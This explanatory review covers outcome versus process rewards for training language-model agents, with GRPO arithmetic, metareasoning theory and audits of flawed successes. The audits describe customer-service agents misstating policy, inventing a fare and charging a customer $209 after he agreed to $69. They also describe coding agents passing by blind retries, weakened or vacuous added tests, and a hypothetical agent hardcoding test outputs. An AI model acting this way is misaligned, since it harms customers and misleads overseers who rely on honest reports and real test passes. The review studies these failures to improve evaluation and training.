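# Rewarding how AI agents reason: verifiable process rewards for planning, exploration and reflection, and whether flawed successes generalise

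## Rewards for results, rewards for steps, and reasoning about reasoning

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many turns in an environment such as a website, a code repository or a simulated kitchen, reading the result of each action before it chooses the next. Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Usually the program scores only the final result, so an agent that guesses the answer receives the same reward as one that finds it by careful search.

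Several research groups have proposed rewarding good steps as well, such as making a plan, looking somewhere new, noticing a mistake or stopping at the right moment. A program decides whether a step earns its reward, without relying on anyone's opinion. Much of the case for this rests on a claim about generalisation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *RLVMR* that training on final success alone often reinforces flawed or inefficient reasoning and leaves agents brittle. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as a flaw.

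### One household task, turn by turn

Much of the evidence comes from ALFWorld, a simulator of household chores that pairs a text version of each scene with a visually rendered one. Language-model agents usually work in the text version. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes six types of task and a training set of 3,553 tasks. The agent may have to put an object somewhere, find and place two of them, clean, heat or cool an object before placing it, or examine something under a lamp. The simulator keeps a list of facts about the scene (for example, the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, and the microwave is closed). When an action changes some of these facts, a template turns the change into a sentence for the agent. If the action fails or changes nothing, the agent reads "Nothing happens." Shridhar and colleagues limited each training attempt to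 50 steps.

*ReAct* (2022), a paper on prompting language models to alternate written thoughts with actions, reproduces a complete attempt at the task "put a clean knife in countertop". The opening text lists the places in the kitchen that can hold an object, including six cabinets, three drawers, three countertops, a fridge and a sink basin. The agent writes a short plan to find and take a knife, clean it at the sink, and put it on a countertop. It then goes to each cabinet in order, followed by each drawer. Cabinets 1, 3 and 4 contain a bowl, a glass bottle and a mug, respectively. The other cabinets and all three drawers are closed, and the agent opens none of them. Countertop 1 has a lettuce, a mug, a pepper shaker and a spoon. The agent finds a knife on countertop 2, the eleventh place it tries. It takes the knife, cleans it at the sink and puts it on countertop 1, completing the task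 in sixteen actions.

Two other agents in *ReAct* failed at the same game. One, prompted to act without writing any thoughts, found the knife at its second stop but gave the cleaning command while standing at a countertop. Nothing happened, and it repeated the same few commands until the end of the record. The other wrote that it needed "a clean knife", picked up the dirty one and put it on the countertop unwashed. It then kept trying to put down a knife it no longer held.

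Agents in more recent training experiments work in much the same way. The ALFWorld prompt in *AdaStep* (2026) contains the task, the number of steps so far, the model's latest observations and actions, and a list of currently available actions. The model reasons in a marked-off passage and then picks one action from the list.

ScienceWorld and WebShop also come up often. ScienceWorld, which Ruoyao Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a text world of school-science procedures. According to *ReflAct* (2025), it gives graded scores, while ALFWorld records only success or failure. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request. In one example from *ReAct*, the request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips under $50. An agent that bought an $85 box of a hundred scored 0.125, while one that chose the right flavour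 and pack size scored 1.0.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

A run, also called a trajectory or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, including all its reasoning, actions and observations. An outcome reward is given once, at the end of a run, for the final result. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) gives the usual formal definition. A run τ at task x is a sequence of actions and observations (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), and a fixed program assigns the finished run a reward R(x, τ) of 0 or 1, for instance by checking the final answer to a maths problem or running unit tests on code. The agent is then trained to maximise the average of R.

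Such a reward is verifiable, meaning that a fixed program, rule or solver decides it, without a human or a learned model as judge. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to two 2024 papers, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. By 2026 it had become the dominant way to train reasoning models after their initial training, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A fixed rule gives the same run the same score every time, but it may still be a bad rule. For example, ALFWorld's success signal reliably reflects where the knife ended up, but not how the agent looked for it.

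A process reward goes to a single step of a run. It often comes from a process reward model, a learned model that scores steps. Because this model is learned, it can make mistakes, and an agent in training can drift towards steps the model overrates. The alternative is a step checker, a fixed rule or solver that decides whether a step earns its reward. In ALFWorld, a simple checker might reward the agent for opening a container it has not yet looked into, since the simulator already has a list of the containers and their contents.

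Early work on process rewards for language models was in mathematics, where a written solution already falls into lines that can be marked separately. Later papers usually cite Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). Most process reward models since then have been trained on human labels or on labels that a program estimates by sampling, and their quality depends on how those labels were produced, as *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out. Work has since moved to agents, whose steps change or reveal something in an environment. When that environment is a simulator, a program can often look up what a step achieved.

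### What a lucky success earns

The standard training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward is still to come, and judges the agent's choices against that prediction. GRPO does without the second model and compares runs with each other. For each task the agent makes a group of G runs with rewards r₁, …, r_G, and run i receives the advantage

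A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in run i gets this same number. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within limits on how far a single update may move the model. Since a run's advantage depends entirely on its peers, GRPO often needs many more samples per task than other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.

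A small task from Sin and colleagues illustrates the consequences. A red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent lifts cups one at a time and may name a cup at any time. It has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which hid nothing, so the red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4.

Suppose that eight runs reach this point and that the cylinder is in fact under cup 4. Three runs lift another cup, learn where the cylinder is and name cup 4. One run names cup 4 straight away and is lucky. The other four name cup 2 and fail. The rewards are four 1s and four 0s, with a mean of 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each successful run gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failed run gets −1. The guess earns exactly what the three searches earn. (Code that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives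 ±0.94, again the same for all four successes.)

The failed runs began with the same two sensible lifts as the successful ones, but in the failed runs those lifts receive −1. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment, and an outcome reward does not solve it within any single run.

The rarer success is within a group, the larger the advantage each success receives. When a share p of the runs succeed, the formula gives each success an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). If only one run in eight succeeds, that is about 2.65, so a fluke on a hard task pushes the model more than two and a half times as hard as a success in the example above. If all eight runs succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (In practice a small constant keeps the division stable, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*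 (2026) notes.) A group in which every run succeeds therefore contributes nothing to learning from rewards, however much the runs differ in quality.

Of the eight runs with the cups, five guessed and three searched. The advantages average −0.6 for the runs that guessed and +1 for those that searched, so GRPO with an outcome reward discourages guessing here on average, given enough runs. But this works only for flaws that often lead to failure. A muddled argument that reliably reaches the right answer gets the same advantages as a sound one, however long training lasts.

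GRPO can also use process rewards. In the *DeepSeekMath* version, a process reward model scores each step, the method normalises all the step scores in the group by their mean and standard deviation, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. The same arithmetic works with scores from a step checker. For example, in a group of just two of the runs above, counted from the point where two cups remain, a checker could give 1 to each step the evidence warrants and 0 to each step it does not. The careful run lifts a cup and then answers, scoring 1 for each step. The lucky run answers at once and scores 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47, so a 1 becomes +0.71 and a 0 becomes −1.41. The careful lift therefore gets an advantage of +1.41 (its own score plus that of the answer after it), the careful answer +0.71 and the lucky guess −1.41.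 An outcome reward would give both runs an advantage of zero, because both are correct. Summing the scores also means that the advantage grows with the number of approved steps, whether or not the task needed them.

### Deciding how to think

Planning, exploring, checking and stopping are all decisions an agent makes about how to go on thinking or looking before it settles on an answer. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the subject a name and a theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) follow that paper in defining meta-reasoning as deciding which computation an agent with limited resources should perform next and when it should stop. Hay, in *Principles of Metalevel Control*, a thesis Russell supervised, asked which computations will best inform a decision and how long an agent should think before it acts.

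The theory weighs the gain from thinking against the time it takes. Liu's notes on a book by Russell and Wefald (*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, 1999) list two cases in which more computation is pointless: when the time it takes outweighs the gain, and when it cannot make a difference. Both apply to the cups. With two cups left, answering at once is worth half the prize on average. Lifting one more cup and then answering is worth the whole prize minus the penalty for a turn, so the lift is worthwhile unless that penalty is more than half the prize. After that lift, the agent knows where the cylinder is and should stop, because another lift could not change its answer.

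The distinction between an action, such as lifting a cup, and a computation matters little for agents, because many of their actions serve only to gather information. Samanta and colleagues go further and treat a whole investigation, including its experiments and tool calls, as one unit of computation that the agent can choose whether to run. Meta-reasoning in this wider sense covers deciding when to plan, explore, check, change course or stop.

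Psychologists studying memory came to similar questions under the name of metacognition. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, described two levels of mental process, an object level that does the work and a meta level that holds a model of it. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, and control runs down from it to start, continue or end an action. They compared monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control brings back no information, so a system that controls itself also needs monitoring. Nelson and Narens also described an experiment in which college students could study each item until they were sure they would get it right. The students stopped far too early and recalled 49% of the items on the test.

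Agents also stop too early, and in these cases one can sometimes tell whether monitoring or control failed. Sin and colleagues had agents list, before each action, the answers they still considered possible. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent had listed several answers, base models (models before the reinforcement learning under study) answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time. Their monitoring was correct on the main point, that the question was still open, but they did not act on it, which is a failure of control. Rewarding more accurate lists would have done little to prevent these early answers.

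### What "flawed" can mean

A flawed success is a run that reaches the right result in a bad way. Researchers use the term for at least three different faults, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The most obvious fault is a logically invalid step. In an example from *ReAct*, a model was asked whether Vanderbilt or Emory is the older university. It wrote that Vanderbilt dates from 1873 and Emory from 1836, wrongly concluded from these dates that Vanderbilt came first, and then correctly answered Emory. A checker needs only the text and some arithmetic to catch such a step.

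An agent can also give an answer without enough evidence for it. The agent that guessed cup 4 made no false statement and no bad inference, but it had no grounds for preferring cup 4 to cup 2. Another agent in *ReAct* had to find out which of two board games, San Marco and About Time, came out first. Its search for San Marco returned a district of Venice, and its search for About Time returned nothing, but the agent wrote that About Time was a film from 2013. It answered San Marco, which was correct, although it had read nothing about either game. The inference was also poor, so the categories overlap. Judging this kind of fault requires considering what the agent had seen, and knowing the true answer can make that harder. Sin and colleagues warn that a language-model judge with access to the hidden answer may reward a lucky guess and penalise an agent that is rightly still unsure.

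The route an agent takes can also be at fault. The agent that cleaned the knife made a good plan and carried it out, but it visited six closed cabinets and drawers without opening any of them, which used up turns and taught it next to nothing. Breaking a rule is also a fault in the route. A coding agent could pass its unit tests by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Its reasoning might be valid at every step and its evidence complete, but nobody would want it to pass that way. We can detect waste only by comparing the route with a shorter one, and rule-breaking only if someone has written the rule down.

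A separate distinction, which applies to all of these, is between flaws in the written reasoning and flaws in the behaviour. In the Emory example, the writing was wrong and the answer was right. The reverse can happen with the cups, when an agent correctly writes that cups 2 and 4 are both possible but then names one of them. GRPO with an outcome reward gives the writing and the action the same advantage, whichever was at fault. We also can't safely assume that the writing produced the action. Nelson and Narens treated people's reports on their own thinking as data to be explained rather than as a direct view of the process. The same caution suits a model's written reasoning, especially in the Emory example, where the answer plainly did not follow from the sentence before it. A count of bad sentences and a count of bad actions therefore measure different things, even in the same set of runs.

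These flaws may differ in how much they hurt performance on unseen tasks, meaning test tasks absent from training. An agent that always lifts two cups and then answers succeeds 75% of the time with four cups, because it finds the cylinder half the time and otherwise guesses between the remaining two. With eight cups, the same habit succeeds 37.5% of the time, while an agent that searches until it knows still succeeds every time if it has enough turns. Walking past closed drawers does little harm in a kitchen where a knife lies in plain view, but it makes the agent fail in one where all the knives are in drawers. A backwards sentence about Vanderbilt and Emory may do no harm on any task if the answer never depended on it.

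## Audits of successful runs: how often the reasoning was flawed

Several groups have examined how agents reached their results in runs that a benchmark had marked as successful. They found flaws in anywhere from under 1% to more than three quarters of a model's successes. The groups studied different models, and they also defined flaws very differently.

### An upgrade at three times the agreed price

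In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) audited customer-service agents on τ-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes a database, and must follow a written company policy. A program checks each run, mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it passes this check but violates proper procedure.

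In one of their transcripts, the agent is Mistral-Large-3. The customer, Omar Rossi, has a basic economy booking from Newark to Chicago in the name of Ivan Garcia. He wants to upgrade it to economy, put his own name on it and add three checked bags. The agent looks up his profile and all four of his reservations and finds the right one, which cost $161 on a gift card. Without looking up any economy fares, it then tells him that he paid $131, that the new price is an estimated $200 and that the difference is $69. Rossi agrees to pay the $69. The agent makes the change, and the booking system returns a new total of $340 and takes $209 from the gift card. The agent reports the $209. It then adds the bags, which are free for Gold members like Rossi, and changes the name, getting his approval for each step.

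The final database matched the expected one, so the run scored 1. τ-bench can also check whether the agent told the customer certain things, but none were specified for this task, so that check passed automatically. If the agent had looked up the fares, quoted $209 and got Rossi's consent, it would have scored the same.

Cao and colleagues find three violations in this run, one of which is doubtful. They treat the $131 as invented because the record shows $161. But $340 minus $131 is the $209 that the system charged, so $131 was probably the fare and the other $30 was for something else. They also write that Rossi left believing he had paid $69 extra, although the agent told him about the $209 after charging it. The other two violations are clear. The agent charged Rossi three times what he had agreed to, and the policy required it to get his consent to the actual amount first. The agent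 therefore guessed about the fare without evidence and broke the rule on consent.

### Four axes and six gates

The audit describes each run along four axes. Utility is the benchmark's own verdict on whether the agent completed the task. Efficiency covers turns, time, tokens and tool calls, and whether any of the calls were redundant. Interaction quality is about the customer's experience, including how many messages the customer had to write, how long the replies were, and whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered direct questions. It also covers tone, use of the right account and protection of personal data. Procedural integrity consists of four consistency checks:

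- Policy compliance: the agent's actions follow the policy.
- Policy faithfulness: its statements about the policy are true.
- Execution consistency: its claims about what it has done match its tool calls.
- Data faithfulness: the prices, dates and other details it reports match what the tools returned.

A success must pass six gates, each scored 0 or 1. These are the four integrity checks, respect for the customer's wishes (intent adherence) and answers to direct questions (question fulfilment). Gated success is the product

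U′ = U · I_pc · I_pf · I_ec · I_df · I_intent · I_qf

where U is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success, and the other terms are the gates in the order just given. A single 0 makes the whole product 0. Tone, account use and personal data are not gates, because all three models had perfect scores on them. Efficiency is not a gate either, so wasted steps never make a success corrupt.

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks, four times per task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

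| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate after the gates | Share of successes that fail a gate | Tasks where all four attempts succeed | The same, after the gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
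| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The gates also change the ranking. In retail, Mistral beats Kimi on plain success and falls well behind it once the gates apply.

The kinds of violation differed by model, at least in the airline runs, which the team read by hand. GPT-5's most common violations were actions the policy did not allow (35%), followed by false statements about the policy (30%). It also repeatedly got the customer's go-ahead and then didn't make the tool call. Nearly half of Kimi's violations (48%) were false or unsupported statements about the policy, such as a 48-hour free cancellation window that does not exist. Mistral's were spread fairly evenly over misreported data (28%), misstated policy (26%) and disallowed actions (24%). Across all its airline runs, Mistral almost always answered the customer's direct questions, but it reported data accurately throughout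 in only 45%.

The gates are all-or-nothing, so the headline figures count minor and serious faults equally. Kimi told one customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified, without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades. That disqualifies a run, and so does charging a customer $209 after they agreed to $69. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. They also note that their audit covers only behaviour, so it would miss an agent that reasoned badly but said and did the right things.

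### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5 judged whether each run, including its own, passed the gates. It read the policy, the correct solution and the full transcript, and had to name the turn where each failure occurred.

Cao and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts in three ways. For unnecessary or disallowed actions, a program compared the agent's actions with those the task required and confirmed about 90% of the judge's findings. For the other kinds of error, people checked a random sample of 150 and confirmed 134. The team also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had labelled corrupt and agreed on 124 of them. With the seven mistakes removed, the corrupt share of airline successes is about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 74% for Mistral, so false alarms explain little of the result. But all three checks started from errors the judge had reported, so they can't be used to estimate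 how many violations it missed or to determine whether it was lenient towards its own runs.

The manual reading also turned up faults in the benchmark. One customer wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket because of a family emergency. The GPT-5 agent correctly refused to cancel the ticket, change it or add insurance to it, and offered a new booking for $186 instead. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had a turn in which to book. The judge marked this as a failure to carry out a promised action. Yet if the agent had made the booking, the benchmark would have failed the run, because the expected database contained no new reservation. (The agent did commit a real violation earlier, when it tried to transfer the customer to a human after being told not to.)

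A Mistral run on another task passed because the agent did not change the booking. The customer wanted business class for three passengers and would pay at most $1,000 extra. The agent quoted a total of $1,197, but that was the fare for one passenger, and three would have cost $3,591. The customer accepted, and again the conversation ended before the agent could act. The correct outcome was to leave the booking unchanged, so the run scored 1. On tasks where nothing should be changed, the database check cannot distinguish a proper refusal from a change that the agent promised but did not make.

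### Coding runs that passed their tests

Audits of coding agents have examined either the steps the agent took or the code it produced. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps, using runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects in which a patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests. Its main sample has 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 issues.

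A program scored these runs without human judges. It used fixed rules to label each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping, based partly on what the agent had already done. For example, reading a file counts as exploration at first, but as verification if the agent has just edited that file. The program then merged other passing runs on the same issue into a branching map of known routes. It scored each run on how much of a known route it covered and how steadily it moved from exploring to editing to testing. By this measure, 20.2% of the passing runs were "Ideal", 69.1% were "Solid" and 10.7% were "Lucky Passes". The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

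In 42 of the 122 lucky passes, the agent kept trying until something worked. In another 41, it made a partial fix, and the tests did not cover the missing part. Nineteen were very short runs with no testing, 17 of them by Claude Opus 4.6, and five were long, unfocused searches. The remaining 15 were valid solutions that took an unusual route. Without these 15, the lucky share falls to 9.4%.

It is hard to say whether even the runs in this smaller group are really lucky passes. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 single actions and agreed on 192, and the program matched 93.8% of the agreed labels. This supports the program's labels for single actions, but not its classification of whole runs. Sahoo and colleagues set the cut-off for a lucky pass at the score that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot sample, so a lucky pass is roughly a passing run that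 resembles a failing one. Surprisingly, redundant steps occurred in 57% of the ideal runs and only 25% of the lucky ones, partly because the best-rated runs tended to be long and thorough.

In two studies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, people read the finished code. For one of them, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. They decided whether they would merge each patch and, if not, whether the main reason was that it did not fix the issue, that it broke other code, or that the code was poor.

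Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, and roughly a third to a half of the test-passing AI patches, depending on the model. Adjusted for the 68% baseline, about half of the test-passing AI patches would not be merged. If anything, the reviewers were lenient, since METR had told them not to require the agent to write tests. On the other hand, the agents had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

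An earlier and much smaller review, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had similar results with stricter criteria. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large repositories without seeing the tests, and METR's researchers read 15 of its patches. Four had passed the tests, but none of the four could be merged as it stood. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not correctly implement the core function. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. METR excluded several other runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub, so the count does not cover copying, which breaks an obvious rule.

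These reviews measure something different from *AgentLens*, because the maintainers saw only the patch and could not object to a chaotic search that ended in good code. When they rejected a patch because it did not fix the issue, the tests had passed a wrong result. That is a fault in the outcome reward, and better tests would catch it without anyone inspecting the agent's steps. Patches rejected for poor style or missing documentation may still fix the issue, but their code does not meet the project's standards.

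Tests are weaker still when the agent can add to them. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark with no independent hidden tests, two model judges (Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) examined all 1,393 runs, including failures. They looked for empty patches, weakened tests, and added tests that either ignored the feature or would pass whatever the code did. Overall flag rates were 1.5% or less for five of the seven agents, 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 and 17.0% for Qwen3. The judges did not have to decide whether a patch was correct, which made their task easier but means that a flag does not prove a false success.

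### Sorting solutions by reasoning and result

In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how a reward would score flawed successes. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write several solutions to each problem in school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programming tasks. They checked each result with a symbolic solver or by running the code. Human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers and code execution, judged the intermediate steps separately.

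This gives four groups: sound reasoning with a correct result, sound reasoning with a wrong result (a near miss, such as a good derivation with a slip in the last line), flawed reasoning with a correct result (a lucky guess), and flawed reasoning with a wrong result. Wang and colleagues scored all the solutions with GRPO's outcome reward and with two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and R-PRM-7B. The scores matched the correctness of the result much more closely than the validity of the steps. Lucky guesses scored about as high as fully correct solutions, and near misses scored about as low as solutions that were wrong in both respects.

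This result was inevitable for the outcome reward, but not for the process reward models. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers often train such models on solutions selected for a correct final answer, so the models learn to favour whatever leads to one. That explanation fits Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K less well, because people wrote the step labels in PRM800K. Another possible explanation is that this model was built for mathematics, while one of the test's three sources was code. The main paper gives no figure for how often the raters agreed with each other, and disagreement about the steps would weaken any correlation with step validity.

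The test covers written solutions, not agents that act over many turns, and it compares scores without estimating how common lucky guesses are. (The paper on FAPO, a training method, estimates that 20 to 40% of correct solutions in mathematics are flawed.) But the test does identify a problem with adding a learned judge of steps to remove flawed successes. If the judge mostly tracks the final answer, it adds little to the outcome reward. A step checker might avoid this, provided its rule does not depend on the final answer. In the Rossi run, for instance, a program could compare the amount the customer last agreed to with the amount the system charged.

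### What a count of successes leaves out

These audits don't show whether outcome rewards caused the agents' flawed reasoning, because the audited models had been through several stages of training and no audit compared a model with its own base model. A model might have learned from human text, before any reinforcement learning, to quote prices it had not looked up. Training on outcomes might even have made this less common.

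To predict what training will do, an audit has to count failures as well as flawed successes. In the example with the cups, a quarter of the successes were guesses, close to GPT-5's rate of corrupt success, but GRPO discouraged guessing because most guesses failed.

*AgentLens* does include failed runs, and its figures suggest that an outcome reward would discourage some flaws more than others. The agent went round in cycles in 33.6% of passing runs and 44.5% of failing ones, so a reward for passing the tests should discourage cycling. Blind retries, in which the agent repeats much the same action without working out what went wrong, appeared in 46.0% of passing runs and 44.9% of failing ones, which suggests that the same reward would do almost nothing to discourage them. This is only a rough guide, because the figures pool eight models and 47 issues, while GRPO compares runs by one model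 on one task.

The audits also did not test how agents with flawed successes perform on unseen tasks. An agent that retries blindly may do badly in a larger repository where every test run is slow, or it may do just as well as before. Sahoo and colleagues suggest training copies of the same model on equally large sets of passing runs, one chosen for quality and one at random, and testing both on tasks held out from training. This would help settle the question, but they leave it to future work.

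## Theory: what a reward on the result alone can teach

An outcome reward can discourage a flaw such as blind retrying only if the outcome carries some information about the steps that led to it. Theoretical findings about how much it carries differ but are compatible, because they rest on different assumptions about how steps combine into an outcome. In some, the information about each step shrinks exponentially as runs get longer. In others, a data set with one label per run is almost as good as one with a label on every step.

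### When every step has to be right

In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a simple mathematical model of an agent's run to argue for process rewards. At each of the run's T steps, the agent takes the right action with probability p, independently of the other steps, and it succeeds only if every action is right. A single adjustable parameter θ sets p for all steps through the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so raising θ makes every step more reliable.

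Training moves θ in proportion to how fast the average reward rises with θ. This slope is the learning signal. On the logistic curve, p itself rises at the rate p(1 − p). A perfect step checker that pays 1 for each right step gives an average reward of Tp per run, so the signal from step rewards is

T · p(1 − p)

With an outcome reward, the average reward is the success rate p^T. Its slope is T · p^(T−1) times the slope of p, which gives

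T · p^T · (1 − p)

Yuan and colleagues summarise this as growth in proportion to T for step rewards and to T · p^T for outcome rewards. With p = 0.9, those terms are 10 against 3.5 at ten steps, and 50 against 0.26 at fifty. The full formulas give smaller numbers but much the same picture:

| Run | Success rate | Step-reward signal | Outcome signal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, p = 0.9 | 35% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
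| 50 steps, p = 0.9 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 0.026 | 175 |
| 50 steps, p = 0.99 | 61% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.6 |

The last two rows have the same length, but the last has hardly any gap. Long runs are a problem for outcome rewards when they make success rare, which they don't if the agent is reliable enough.

A small signal need not matter much, since one can multiply it by a larger number. GRPO does something like this when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In very large groups, the outcome signal then falls with the square root of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. But real groups are small. At fifty steps and p = 0.9, one run in 194 succeeds, so about 96% of groups of eight contain no success at all. Every advantage in such a group is zero, and no rescaling can help. At ten steps, only about 3% of groups are empty in this way. (Yuan and colleagues leave GRPO's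 normalisation and its limit on the size of updates out of their analysis.)

Flawed successes cannot occur in this model, because a run with even one wrong step fails. The only problem with the outcome reward here is that runs earn it too rarely, which slows learning. The result therefore does not support the separate claim that outcome rewards reinforce bad reasoning.

### A checker that makes mistakes

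The step-reward signal above assumes a perfect checker. Yuan and colleagues also bound the damage from an imperfect one. The learning signal is an average, over the agent's steps, of the reward times a quantity called the score, which measures how the probability of the chosen action responds to a change in the model. Suppose the checker disagrees with a perfect one on a share ε of the steps. The two rewards then differ only on those steps, and by exactly 1. If no score is larger than G in size, the two signals differ by at most

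G · ε

In the same small model with p = 0.9, a right step scores +0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, so G is 0.9 and the correct signal is 0.09 per step. A checker that approves everything disagrees with the perfect one on 10% of steps, so the bound allows a bias of 0.09. The actual bias is that large, because a reward that never varies provides no signal. A checker that approves half of the wrong steps judges 95% of all steps correctly but still loses half the signal. If it instead rejected the same number of right steps, it would lose only an eighteenth of the signal. Once the agent is fairly good, overall accuracy is a poor guide to a checker's quality, because most steps are right and the errors that lose the most signal are on the few wrong ones.

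Yuan and colleagues stress that the bias grows in proportion to ε but not with the length of the run. This holds for an average over steps, and they note in their appendix that a sum over all the steps may add a factor for length. They also assume that the situations the agent meets stay fixed while it learns, so the bound covers one update at a time. It does not cover an agent that drifts over many updates towards the steps the checker wrongly approves, which would raise ε.

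That drift is a serious possibility because step rewards, as Yuan and colleagues prove, train the agent to a first approximation to imitate whichever of its own actions the checker approved. The agent learns the best actions if the checker approves exactly those, and otherwise it learns the checker's rule.

### Evidence that is useful only together

A similar shortage of signal affects the search for evidence. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, study questions about long documents. The program splits a document into numbered chunks, and the model lists the chunks it will rely on before it answers. Some of the chunks are essential. The proof assumes that the average reward for the answer depends only on which essential chunks the model has chosen, and that choosing one more never lowers it. Under an outcome reward, the signal for choosing essential chunk j is then at most

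p_j(1 − p_j) · δ_j · Pr(E_j)

Here p_j is the model's current probability of choosing the chunk, and δ_j is the most the chunk can add to the reward. E_j is the event that the model has also chosen the other chunks that make this one useful.

Suppose a question needs four chunks, with no credit for fewer, and the model picks each independently with probability 0.2. For any one chunk, the model picks the other three only 0.8% of the time, so the outcome signal for that chunk is 0.16 × 0.008, or about 0.0013. An added reward of 1 for each essential chunk contributes 0.16 to the signal regardless of the other choices, which is 125 times as much. But if each chunk earned partial credit by itself, Pr(E_j) would be 1 and the outcome signal would not vanish. The proof therefore applies to evidence whose pieces are worth little separately, as when a question can be answered only by combining several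 passages.

A model could earn the simple reward in the proof by listing every chunk in the document. For training, Chen, Shieh and Bing used an F-score, which combines the share of essential chunks found with the share of listed chunks that are essential, and gives more weight to the first. A right answer earns 2 with perfect evidence and 1 with no correct evidence, so an unsupported correct guess still earns half the reward of a supported answer. A wrong answer with perfect evidence earns 0.1.

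The training set had 46,000 questions. With the outcome reward alone, the share of essential chunks that the model found soon levelled off, and so did its accuracy on the training questions. With the evidence reward, both kept rising. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 73.2 to 88.9 on RULER-QA, a test of question answering over long texts, and from 73.6 to 78.4 on LongReason. These results fit the theory well, but a language model chose the "essential" chunks, so the fixed list used to compute the reward may contain errors. The model also read each document in a single turn, but an agent that has to search for its evidence over many turns faces the same difficulty if no single finding raises the reward on its own.

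### Agents that recover

The exponential gap in the small model depends on the rule that one wrong step ruins the run. Yuan and colleagues say that long agent tasks often work this way, and give the example of Sudoku, where a single wrong digit spoils the solution. They acknowledge that step rewards may bring only a constant-factor improvement on other tasks.

Step rewards have a much smaller advantage over outcome rewards when the agent can make a few mistakes and still succeed. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.8 and needs fifty right steps. If a single mistake means failure, it succeeds about once in 70,000 runs, and the step-reward signal is some 56,000 times the outcome signal. If a wrong step only wastes a turn and the agent has sixty turns, it succeeds 32% of the time, and the ratio falls to about nine.

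Many of the runs described so far allowed this kind of recovery, including the search for the knife and the coding runs that passed after blind retries. Other steps can't be undone, as when the airline agent charged a customer more than he had agreed to. Realistic tasks probably mix both kinds of step, and we would need to measure how often runs succeed after a mistake to know which formula is closer.

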